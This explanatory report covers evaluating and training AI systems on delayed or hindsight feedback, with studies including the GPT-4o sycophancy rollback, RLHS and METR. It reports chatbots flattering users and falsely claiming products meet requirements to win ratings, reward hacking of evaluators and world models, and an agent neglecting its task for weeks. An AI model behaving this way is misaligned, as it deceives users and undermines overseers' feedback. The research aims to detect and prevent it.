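Optimising for an index doesn't always make it unreliable. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares policies for deciding which customers a firm should target. It reports that after the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from effects on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing a policy by short-term revenue alone brought no detectable improvement on what the firm was already doing. But a policy that only decides whom to target has few ways to raise the index without raising revenue. A language model can write almost anything, so it has many more ways to raise an index without improving the outcome the index is meant to predict.

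### How often early and late results disagree

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments a year and care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that effects rarely change from positive in the short run to negative in the long run, or the reverse.

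*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 experiments at Netflix and compared predictions made after 14 days with effects measured on day 63. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the early predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a significant positive effect on day 63. Overall agreement can be high even when early predictions miss many of the effects that matter, because predictions and later results easily agree on changes that make no clear difference.

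Netflix's early measure was the late outcome, observed sooner. Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to beat such a measure with a more elaborate index. This suggests asking users of the dispute chatbot after three days, as well as after 30, whether their dispute has got worse. The Netflix results give little indication of how well a thumbs up would do, because it is a different kind of measure.

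The exceptions are more relevant to chatbots than the general rule is. Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content, as in these examples that Sigerson and colleagues collected.

| Change | Early result | Late result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranks posts with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait | More activity by most measures after one month | Less activity after two years |
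| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

In each case, lower quality produced better results at first and worse results later. The same could happen with a chatbot that flatters its users. But these later results measure how much people use a product, so a chatbot that makes people dependent on it would score well. A company that wants to know about harm has to measure it directly, as well as usage.

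### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. OpenAI believes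 that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish figures showing how much the ratings contributed.

The checks before release included a small version of step 4. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. These results and most of the automated tests were positive. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to rely on the positive results from users. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the earlier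 version.

The episode shows that users can rate a model well even when its developer later judges its behaviour harmful. It is weaker evidence about delayed harm, because OpenAI recognised the problem within days and did not report following up on what happened to users. Some experts had sensed the problem in short sessions before the release, so at least part of the failure came from whose brief judgements OpenAI relied on, and waiting longer was not the only remedy.

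OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that people come to regret, but not with bad advice that they never recognise as bad.

### Ratings of conversations that may mislead users

A study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggests that some users stay satisfied in this way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning that a user might come away with false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and no researcher read them. In a validation test, over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

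The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to do. An example of severe potential is a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them. Some conversations also contained signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written for them. The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice will never go back and tell the chatbot.

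To study ratings, the researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table combines the two samples. The rates are for the week in December and come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last two columns compare the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

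| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Ratings where there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings where there were signs of real disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | above average | above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | above average | below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | above average | below average |

Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards, but the study did not ask anyone to rate the same conversation twice. The last two columns compare different conversations, and the classifier partly relied on expressions of regret to decide which belonged in the last column. People who wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent were, unsurprisingly, less likely to give a thumbs up. The lower ratings show that regret affects ratings when it comes before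 the rating, but not how many of the satisfied users would change their minds later.

Users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave above-average ratings, and most of them still expressed those beliefs in the conversation. Asking them again a month later might not have helped unless they had since learned that they were wrong. To detect such harm, an auditor needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the belief is true or whether the user lost money.

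Self-selection could explain some of the high ratings. The sample contains only people who chose to rate, and Anthropic thinks people are more likely to rate a conversation that is notably good or bad. People who ask a chatbot about their relationships may also give a thumbs up more readily than people who ask it to fix their code. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each topic, which counts against this second explanation, but they could not see how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

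Users may also simply like being told what to do, a possibility Sharma and colleagues call "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who knowingly hands over a decision and is happy with the result has not necessarily been harmed.

The researchers then checked whether a reward model would pass these preferences on to a chatbot. They wrote 360 artificial prompts intended to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best from sets of various sizes. A larger set gives the reward model more influence over the result, so if it favoured disempowering replies, their share should rise with the size of the set. The share barely rose or fell. This reward model therefore did not show the strong preference for disempowering replies that the thumbs ratings suggested, but it did little to discourage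 such replies either.

### Experiments with flattering replies

Random assignment removes the problem of self-selection. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined a conflict in which most people would judge them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and another to disapprove.

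The results of the third experiment look much like the made-up audit. Compared with users of the critical chatbot, users of the sycophantic one

- rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher,
- were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions,
- were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

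The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined conflicts, where people's conviction that they were right rose by 43% and 62% and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% and 28%. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they believed a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the difference may come partly from the critical version making people more willing to apologise, not only from the sycophantic one making them less willing. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

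The study also measured only short-term outcomes. Participants reported their intentions right after the conversation, and the researchers did not check whether anyone apologised in the following weeks. Those intentions might change if people cool down overnight or talk to a friend who disagrees with the chatbot. Still, the measured effect shows that, even within a single session, ratings can move in the opposite direction to something the designer cares about. A designer could have caught this by asking one more question alongside the rating.

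Part of the harm in these conflicts falls on the other person, who never used the chatbot. That person doesn't get an apology, and the user's ratings won't record this, no matter how late the designer collects them. If advice affects other people, the audit also needs to measure outcomes for them.

### Harm that builds up over many conversations

An audit that follows up single conversations can detect harm caused by one conversation, but it will probably miss harm that builds up over many. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot makes a user 1% less likely to talk a problem over with friends. That change is far too small to detect in a sample of 600, but after 60 conversations the user would be 45% less likely to talk a problem over with friends.

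To find such effects, a company has to assign each user to one version for weeks or months and measure the outcome at the start and at the end. It should also sample users instead of conversations. Suppose 90 users have one conversation each and 10 heavy users have 30 each. The heavy users are 10% of the people but have 77% of the conversations. A random sample of conversations shows how often a conversation goes wrong, but the company needs a random sample of users to estimate how many people are harmed. Because heavy users are so rare, it may want to sample more of them.

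Neither the GPT-4o episode nor the studies of Claude and of flattering replies tested this. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations. They found that in most groups of conversations involving distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, typically because the user looked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. With value judgements and actions, the more common pattern was a steady series of similar requests. Anthropic notes that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may therefore miss patterns that emerge over time.

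Several randomised trials have followed people for longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial that varied how people interacted with a chatbot and what they talked about. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, none of which a rating of one reply can capture. Such a trial can show how the assigned type of conversation affects these outcomes. Comparing heavy and light users within the trial is less reliable if participants choose how much to chat, because loneliness can cause heavy use as well as result from it.

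Sharma and colleagues also cite two trials of sustained chatbot use from 2025, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit for people's psychological health or well-being. The title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper states that people readily follow personal advice from AI. A designer who took this willingness as a sign of the advice's value would therefore have been too optimistic. However, these results don't show that the chatbots made anyone worse off.

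A follow-up of a few weeks may also be too short. Participants at the platform workshop said that when a social media company changes how it ranks content, half of the long-term effect on daily use takes around a month to appear. If effects on chatbot users developed at the same pace and levelled off smoothly, a four-week trial would capture about half of the final effect, and a three-month trial almost 90%. Some effects take longer to develop. In an advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

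Developers keep changing their chatbots, which complicates longer trials. By the time a year-long comparison ends, the version a company set out to test may be several updates out of date. The company can keep a small random group of users on the old version, as Facebook did for two years with its quality checks, and compare them with everyone else. This measures the combined effect of all the updates, so if the groups differ, the company still has to find out which update was responsible.

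## Asking for the judgement after the consequences are known

An audit can show that immediate ratings are misleading, but the designer still needs better judgements to train on. One option is to ask evaluators to judge the agent's behaviour only after they know what it led to. If waiting would take too long or do harm, the designer can show them simulated consequences instead.

### Forecasts that a chatbot can influence

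The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so people who rate it straight away have to predict the outcome. Suppose a chatbot in an online shop recommends a television to someone who wants to watch 3D films. The television is worth +1 to the buyer if it plays 3D films and −1 if it doesn't. A buyer who thinks it will play them with probability p expects a value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The chatbot can change this expected value by changing p, but it can't change whether the television plays 3D films.

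| | Chatbot gives the true odds | Chatbot claims that it plays 3D films |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that it does | 30% | 30% |
| Buyer's estimate after the conversation | 30% | 95% |
| Foresight value of buying it | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Hindsight value of buying it | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define both values in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). The foresight value is the total reward people expect from what they do after the conversation, given their current beliefs. The hindsight value replaces their forecast with that of a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of their actions. In both cases people act on their own beliefs, so someone who trusts a false claim may buy the television. But only the foresight value also uses those beliefs to predict how well the purchase turns out. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the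 chatbot for making people too optimistic.

A shopper can read every word the chatbot writes and still give a misleading rating, because the consequences have not happened yet. Lang and colleagues studied a different problem, in which evaluators could not see everything the agent had done.

Rating in hindsight removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead only if its words affect the simulated outcome solely through the user's actions. If the world model's prompt includes the conversation, the model may simulate a television that plays 3D films because the chatbot said it does, and the false claim will then get a good rating. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

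They argue that even an inaccurate world model can then help, because the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort its predictions. But training can still exploit an existing error in the world model. If the model underestimates the risk of a disk failure as badly as the evaluator who put it at 5%, the server agent will learn to delete the backups without misleading anyone.

The condition is also hard to meet when the chatbot's words are part of the action. If the chatbot drafts a letter to a landlord, the world model needs the letter as input to predict the reply. Training could then favour letters for which the world model wrongly predicts a favourable reply.

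Evaluators also need to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of consequences, the steps they don't see can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The table gives this limit for rewards between 0 and 1 per step.

| Steps of consequences shown | Limit at γ = 0.9 | Limit at γ = 0.99 |
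|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 60 |
| 300 | practically 0 | 5 |

Fifty steps are plenty with a discount factor of 0.9, but with 0.99 more than half of the possible difference could still come later. This is a worst case, and for the server agent, 35 steps of hindsight after the deletion are enough. But a designer who doesn't know when the harm will appear can't rely on such a short window.

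### Training shop assistants on simulated outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses (*RLHS*, final version in *Findings of ACL*, 2026). Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, while the customer had to ask about them. Some features were "not specified", so the honest answer was sometimes "I don't know".

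The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as the evaluator. For each of the three tasks, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons of two chatbots' service, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. Under immediate feedback, the evaluator compared the conversations without knowing how the customer's choice turned out, while under hindsight feedback it learned the outcome first.

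The researchers used a utility score to measure how well customers did. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Options A and B both could, and cost $1,807 and $1,475. Option C cost $953, but its listing had no information about 3D.

| Customer's choice | Utility |
|---|---|
| B, the cheapest option known to work | 1,475 / 1,475 = 1 |
| A, which works but costs more | 1,475 / 1,807 = 0.82 |
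| No purchase | 0 |
| C, if it turns out not to play 3D films | −1 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that all three could play 3D films, and the customer bought C. One trained with hindsight said that C's listing didn't specify this and pointed out that B was the cheaper of the other two, and the customer bought B.

The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers used two training methods, PPO and DPO. In PPO, as in the usual loop, a reward model scores the chatbot's new replies. DPO adjusts the chatbot directly to fit the recorded comparisons.

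| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. By the end of PPO training, customers rated the chatbot about 4.9 out of 5 on average, yet at least 71% of them must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, because only such a purchase has negative utility. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. The restaurant and course tasks, run with Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. Immediate feedback did more damage under PPO than under DPO, probably because PPO keeps trying new replies and so has more chances to find ones that please customers without helping them.

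"Partial hindsight" means that the evaluator learns only part of the outcome, such as whether the purchased product meets the requirement. The researchers also tried full hindsight, which aligned ratings with utility, but they consider partial hindsight more realistic. Partial hindsight can miss some deception. In another of their examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A, at $950, and B, at $770, both had them, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought A, which met the requirement. A rating based on that purchase wouldn't reflect the $180 the customer could have saved, because the evaluator wouldn't know that B also had adjustable racks.

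### What shoppers thought before and after

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Half talked to a version trained on immediate feedback, and half to one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

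| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that relied on those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the one that served people much better. Immediate ratings correlated with utility only for the hindsight-trained chatbot.

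This is good evidence that knowing the outcome changes people's ratings. It is weaker evidence about the effect of time, because the whole session took about five minutes. Participants also had no personal need for the product and didn't live with it afterwards.

Both versions were trained only on shopping conversations, so the researchers used TrustLLM and HaluEval, two collections of standard tests, to see whether the effects carried over to other tasks.

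| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM, answers that change with the user's preference (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| TrustLLM, refusals to disclose private email addresses | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| HaluEval, accuracy on question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, accuracy on summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

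Hindsight training did best on all of these and beat immediate feedback on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some differences are small, especially for answers that change with the user's preference, but the results suggest that a chatbot trained to please shoppers can become less reliable in general.

The main weakness is that a language model supplied all the training judgements. Liang and colleagues checked its choices against people's in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But if its true rate of agreement with the majority were only 74%, it would still match them in all ten scenarios about 5% of the time.

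The consequences also followed from a single decision by the customer, who bought something that either met the requirement or did not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over several stages.

The simulated outcomes were also unusually easy to get right, because a product list determined whether a purchase met the requirement. To test a weaker simulator, the researchers replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. Under PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This suggests that the method can tolerate mild errors, but simulated disputes with landlords would have no product list to check against and could contain more serious ones.

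### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

Some consequences appear before a conversation ends. If someone wants help with an article, a rater judging a single reply may find a drafted conclusion more helpful than a question about tone, even if the question would lead to a better article.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply by simulating what comes next. A language model plays a user with a goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is then based on the whole conversation, combining how well the result meets the user's goal, a penalty for the amount of text, and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

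The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to edit documents, write programs and solve maths problems in conversation. The table compares one trained version with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask more questions.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
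| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% on these measures, relative to the prompted model's scores. The 32% improvement in maths is therefore a gain of four percentage points. In document editing, simulating later turns worked better than scoring the reply alone, and simulating up to three turns was generally better than simulating one.

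Models did all the judging in training, but 201 people then used the assistants to write documents. They were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained assistant and spent 10.4% less time on average. Both measures cover the writing session, not what happened when someone used the document.

The method also doesn't meet the independence condition in *RLHS*. The simulated user has to read the assistant's replies to respond to them, and the model that rates engagement may favour replies that are merely pleasant. The measure of success is safer, because it compares the result with a known solution or runs tests on it. But the simulation ends with the conversation or earlier, so a program that passes the tests and loses data a month later still gets the highest score.

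### Asking real users again

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected later ratings from people who had used chatbots in their daily lives. For two weeks, a browser extension asked eight people to rate their conversations about topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When they later opened a related email, such as a booking confirmation, the extension asked them to rate the conversation again. Of the 182 conversations it recorded, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

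| Quality rated | Second rating higher | Second rating lower |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most changes were for the worse, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the five tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. The 71 pairs of ratings also came from only eight people.

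Interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently passed it on to colleagues, then lowered the rating after one of the colleagues pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another participant rated an answer as more relevant and accurate after reading several papers on the topic.

These cases show that a real delay can add to a simulation, because users consult other people and sources and may run into problems no designer thought to simulate. But the method still depends on users finding out the consequences. A related email doesn't show that a user followed the advice, and about 69% of the conversations concerned homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't tell whether later ratings were more accurate or reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than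 it was. They did not train a model on the ratings, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would improve a chatbot.

### Tracing a failure back to its cause

A program can often check whether an agent that operates software has completed its task, but it is hard to tell which step caused a failure. In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own model reads the full record of each failed run, picks up to three steps that contributed to the failure, and writes a correction for each. Training then teaches the agent to act at those steps without the correction as it would have acted with it.

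The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on two benchmarks. BFCL v3 requires an agent to call software functions over several turns, and AppWorld requires it to complete tasks in simulated apps. The table gives average success rates.

| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Reward for final success only | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback on every step, based on what happens next | 28.3% | 7.7% |
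| Hindsight feedback applied to the whole failed run | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Hindsight feedback applied to selected steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

The third row matters most for delayed harm. Feedback based on what happens right after a step can miss mistakes whose effects come later. Yeo and colleagues note that an agent can call a function correctly and get a plausible result, but make an assumption that causes trouble only several turns later.

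The placement of the feedback also matters. In a separate test on BFCL v3, giving the agent a correction just before the selected step raised its success rate by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points when the same correction came at the start of the run.

In this study, each benchmark determined whether a run had succeeded and the model chose the steps to correct, with no human judges. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, independently looked for the steps that had caused the failures. The two models agreed to within one turn for 93% of the obvious execution errors and 85% of the errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation. Their agreement doesn't rule out mistakes they have in common.

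In the server example, such a system could trace the lost data back to the deletion at step 5. But *HINT-SD* examines only failed runs. If the benchmark checks for free disk space and not for lost data, the run counts as a success, so it is never examined for the mistake.

### Replaying weeks of real events

Some tasks last for weeks, but a designer can test an agent on them faster by replaying recorded events. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with news, market data and social-media posts. Each of its eight tasks covers between 14 days and about two months. An agent might have to deliver a daily digest of popular posts, or warn of a sudden price change before it happens. The agent sees only information available at that point in the replay, and the clock jumps forward while it waits. Programs score its decisions against what really happened, so no person or model has to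 judge them.

One run shows why the length of the test matters. An agent based on Claude Haiku worked normally for the first week of the digest task, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the remaining digests on the last day. An evaluator who saw only clips from the first week would have had no reason to object.

In two tasks, agents could learn from the results of their earlier decisions. The researchers tried adding each day's results to the agent's memory, and also tried running three copies of the agent and following whichever had done best so far. In predicting which Reddit posts would become popular, memory improved the average score in five of six set-ups, and following the best copy improved it in all six. Neither method consistently helped with predicting price changes. The agents learned while they were working, and the underlying models were not retrained.

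Replay works because the recorded world changes in the same way whatever the agent does. That is reasonable for an agent that monitors news, but it means replay can't show harms that the agent itself causes. For example, a recording of a server with its backups intact can't show what would have happened if an agent had deleted them. To show that, the designer needs a simulation that responds to the agent's actions.

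### What it costs to know the outcome

The most obvious drawback is delay. The Atari experiments showed that evaluators should keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes. If the company with the dispute chatbot waits 30 days for each batch of hindsight ratings, ten rounds of training take about ten months.

Collecting real outcomes can also expose users to harm. To match the number of comparisons Liang and colleagues used for one task, the company would need 11,000 pairs of conversations, or 22,000 conversations. If disputes got worse after 5% of them, as under the old version in the made-up audit, that would be 1,100 users. Many of those disputes might have got worse anyway. But to get evidence about replies it suspects are harmful, the company would also have to try them on users, which is hard to justify when those users could lose their homes or jobs.

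Later outcomes are often noisier than immediate ones because more things influence them. In *ReLiveGym*, differences between repeated runs of the same model in the same set-up explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or how the agent scheduled its work. This was true of all eight tasks, though Jin and colleagues compared only the five strongest models in each. Some of the variation comes from individual decisions, but an early choice can also affect a whole run. In the Reddit task, one run checked for posts every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100, while another run of the same model checked every six hours and scored 38. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well next time.

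Luck can even make hindsight ratings favour the wrong action. Suppose the disk now fails in only 15% of runs. Deleting the backups is then worth 2 − 20 × 0.15 = −1 on average, so the agent should keep them. But in 85% of runs the disk survives, and an evaluator who knows only this outcome compares a gain of 2 points with a gain of 0. By the usual formula, evaluators prefer deletion 88% of the time when the disk survives and almost never when it fails, or about 75% of the time overall. A reward model that gives deletion a single score will therefore rate it about 1.1 points above keeping the backups. An evaluator who knew the odds and judged the decision immediately would have done better.

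Simulation has an advantage over waiting because it can show many outcomes of the same decision rather than only one. If evaluators see the total from 20 simulated continuations, deletion looks better only about 18% of the time. Designers who use real outcomes can instead average numerical outcomes over many similar cases. They can also ask evaluators whether the decision was sensible given what the agent knew, but evaluators who know the outcome may find it hard to ignore.

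Finally, evaluators can take into account only the consequences they learn about. The shopping simulation covered whether a product met a requirement, but not whether the buyer would still want it a year later or what the cumulative effect of a hundred purchases would be. Waiting longer doesn't help if users never discover the harm, which some of the ratings of Claude suggest can happen.

### When to wait and when to simulate

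Waiting makes sense if the outcome comes soon, the possible harm is small and reversible, and someone can check what happened. A user who asks for a recipe or a short program will often know within a day whether it worked. The designer can then request a second rating and ask a factual question, such as whether the program ran. If outcomes depend heavily on chance, the designer should average them over many cases before using them in training.

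Simulation is better if the outcome comes late or the harm would be serious, provided that the designer knows what determines the consequences. For the server, the designer can run the agent on a copy, make the disk fail at various times, and show evaluators whether the data survive. If a language model has to predict the outcome, the designer should first test it on past cases that it has not seen and whose outcomes are known. In either case, evaluators should see several possible outcomes of each decision, as well as what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

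The two approaches also work together. A company could train its dispute chatbot on simulated outcomes, release it to a small group of users and track their disputes for 30 days. If disputes get worse more often than the simulation predicted, the company should correct the simulation before training on it again.

Neither approach works if the harm is too serious to risk and nobody can simulate it reliably. For example, an agent's changes to a hospital's records system might cause problems years later, depending on how staff adapt to the changes. In such cases, evaluators have to judge the agent's plans without knowing the outcome, preferably before it acts, and the designer has to limit what the agent can do without approval.

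## Judging long work in parts

An evaluator needs time to read an agent's work before judging it, and agents now take on jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes in about half of its attempts. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

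Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time-horizon estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update that November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

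These figures may overstate what agents do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage only much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a benchmark. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

The log of even a moderately long job is too long to read in full. At 2 seconds per step, an evaluator needs almost 3 hours to read a log of 5,000 steps, and five and a half hours to compare two. Cutting the logs into short clips saves time, but the evaluator can't see what connects the clips. Decomposed evaluation is meant to avoid this problem by judging smaller parts of a long piece of work and then combining the judgements.

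### Helpers for the evaluator

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training AI helpers for evaluators, a method they call recursive reward modelling:

1. People train a first agent on a task they can judge unaided, such as summarising a plot.
2. This agent helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, such as writing a novel.
3. The second agent helps them judge a third on a harder task still, and so on.

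To judge a novel, for example, people could use helpers that summarise the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel.

The method assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, which is often true. It can take a very long time to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. The assumption fails for bare yes-or-no answers. To check a "yes" to "Is it safe to delete these backups?", a person has to work out the answer again. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

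They list delayed effects among the reasons people need help, and give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. But a helper that reads quickly doesn't necessarily know what will happen later. In the server example, it could search the machine and report that no other copy of the data exists, but it could only forecast a future disk failure, and people would find that forecast hard to check. METR's November update gives some reason for caution. Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Helpers may therefore be least reliable on the questions where evaluators most need their judgement.

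The list of things to check also has to be complete. If no helper checks for lost data, the next agent may learn to free disk space by deleting data that should be kept. Leike and colleagues propose that one agent draw up the list and another look for omissions, or that people judge the list by later outcomes. They leave open whether the mistakes of early helpers grow or shrink as later agents build on them.

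In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 experiments with short clips, expects simple human feedback to run into trouble partly because "evaluating consequences is hard". He considers recursive reward modelling a plausible approach for systems slightly beyond human ability, and notes that it builds directly on ordinary human feedback.

### Summarising a book without reading it

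Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of this idea on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The books in their training set averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 to a group at first, and repeated the process until one summary of the whole book remained. At each step, its input also included earlier summaries for context.

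Wu and colleagues had evaluators compare two summaries of the same input. Near the top of the tree of summaries, the input was itself a set of summaries, so evaluators didn't have to read the book. If each level shortens the text by a factor of ten, 100,000 words become 10,000 and then 1,000. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if evaluators had read the whole book.

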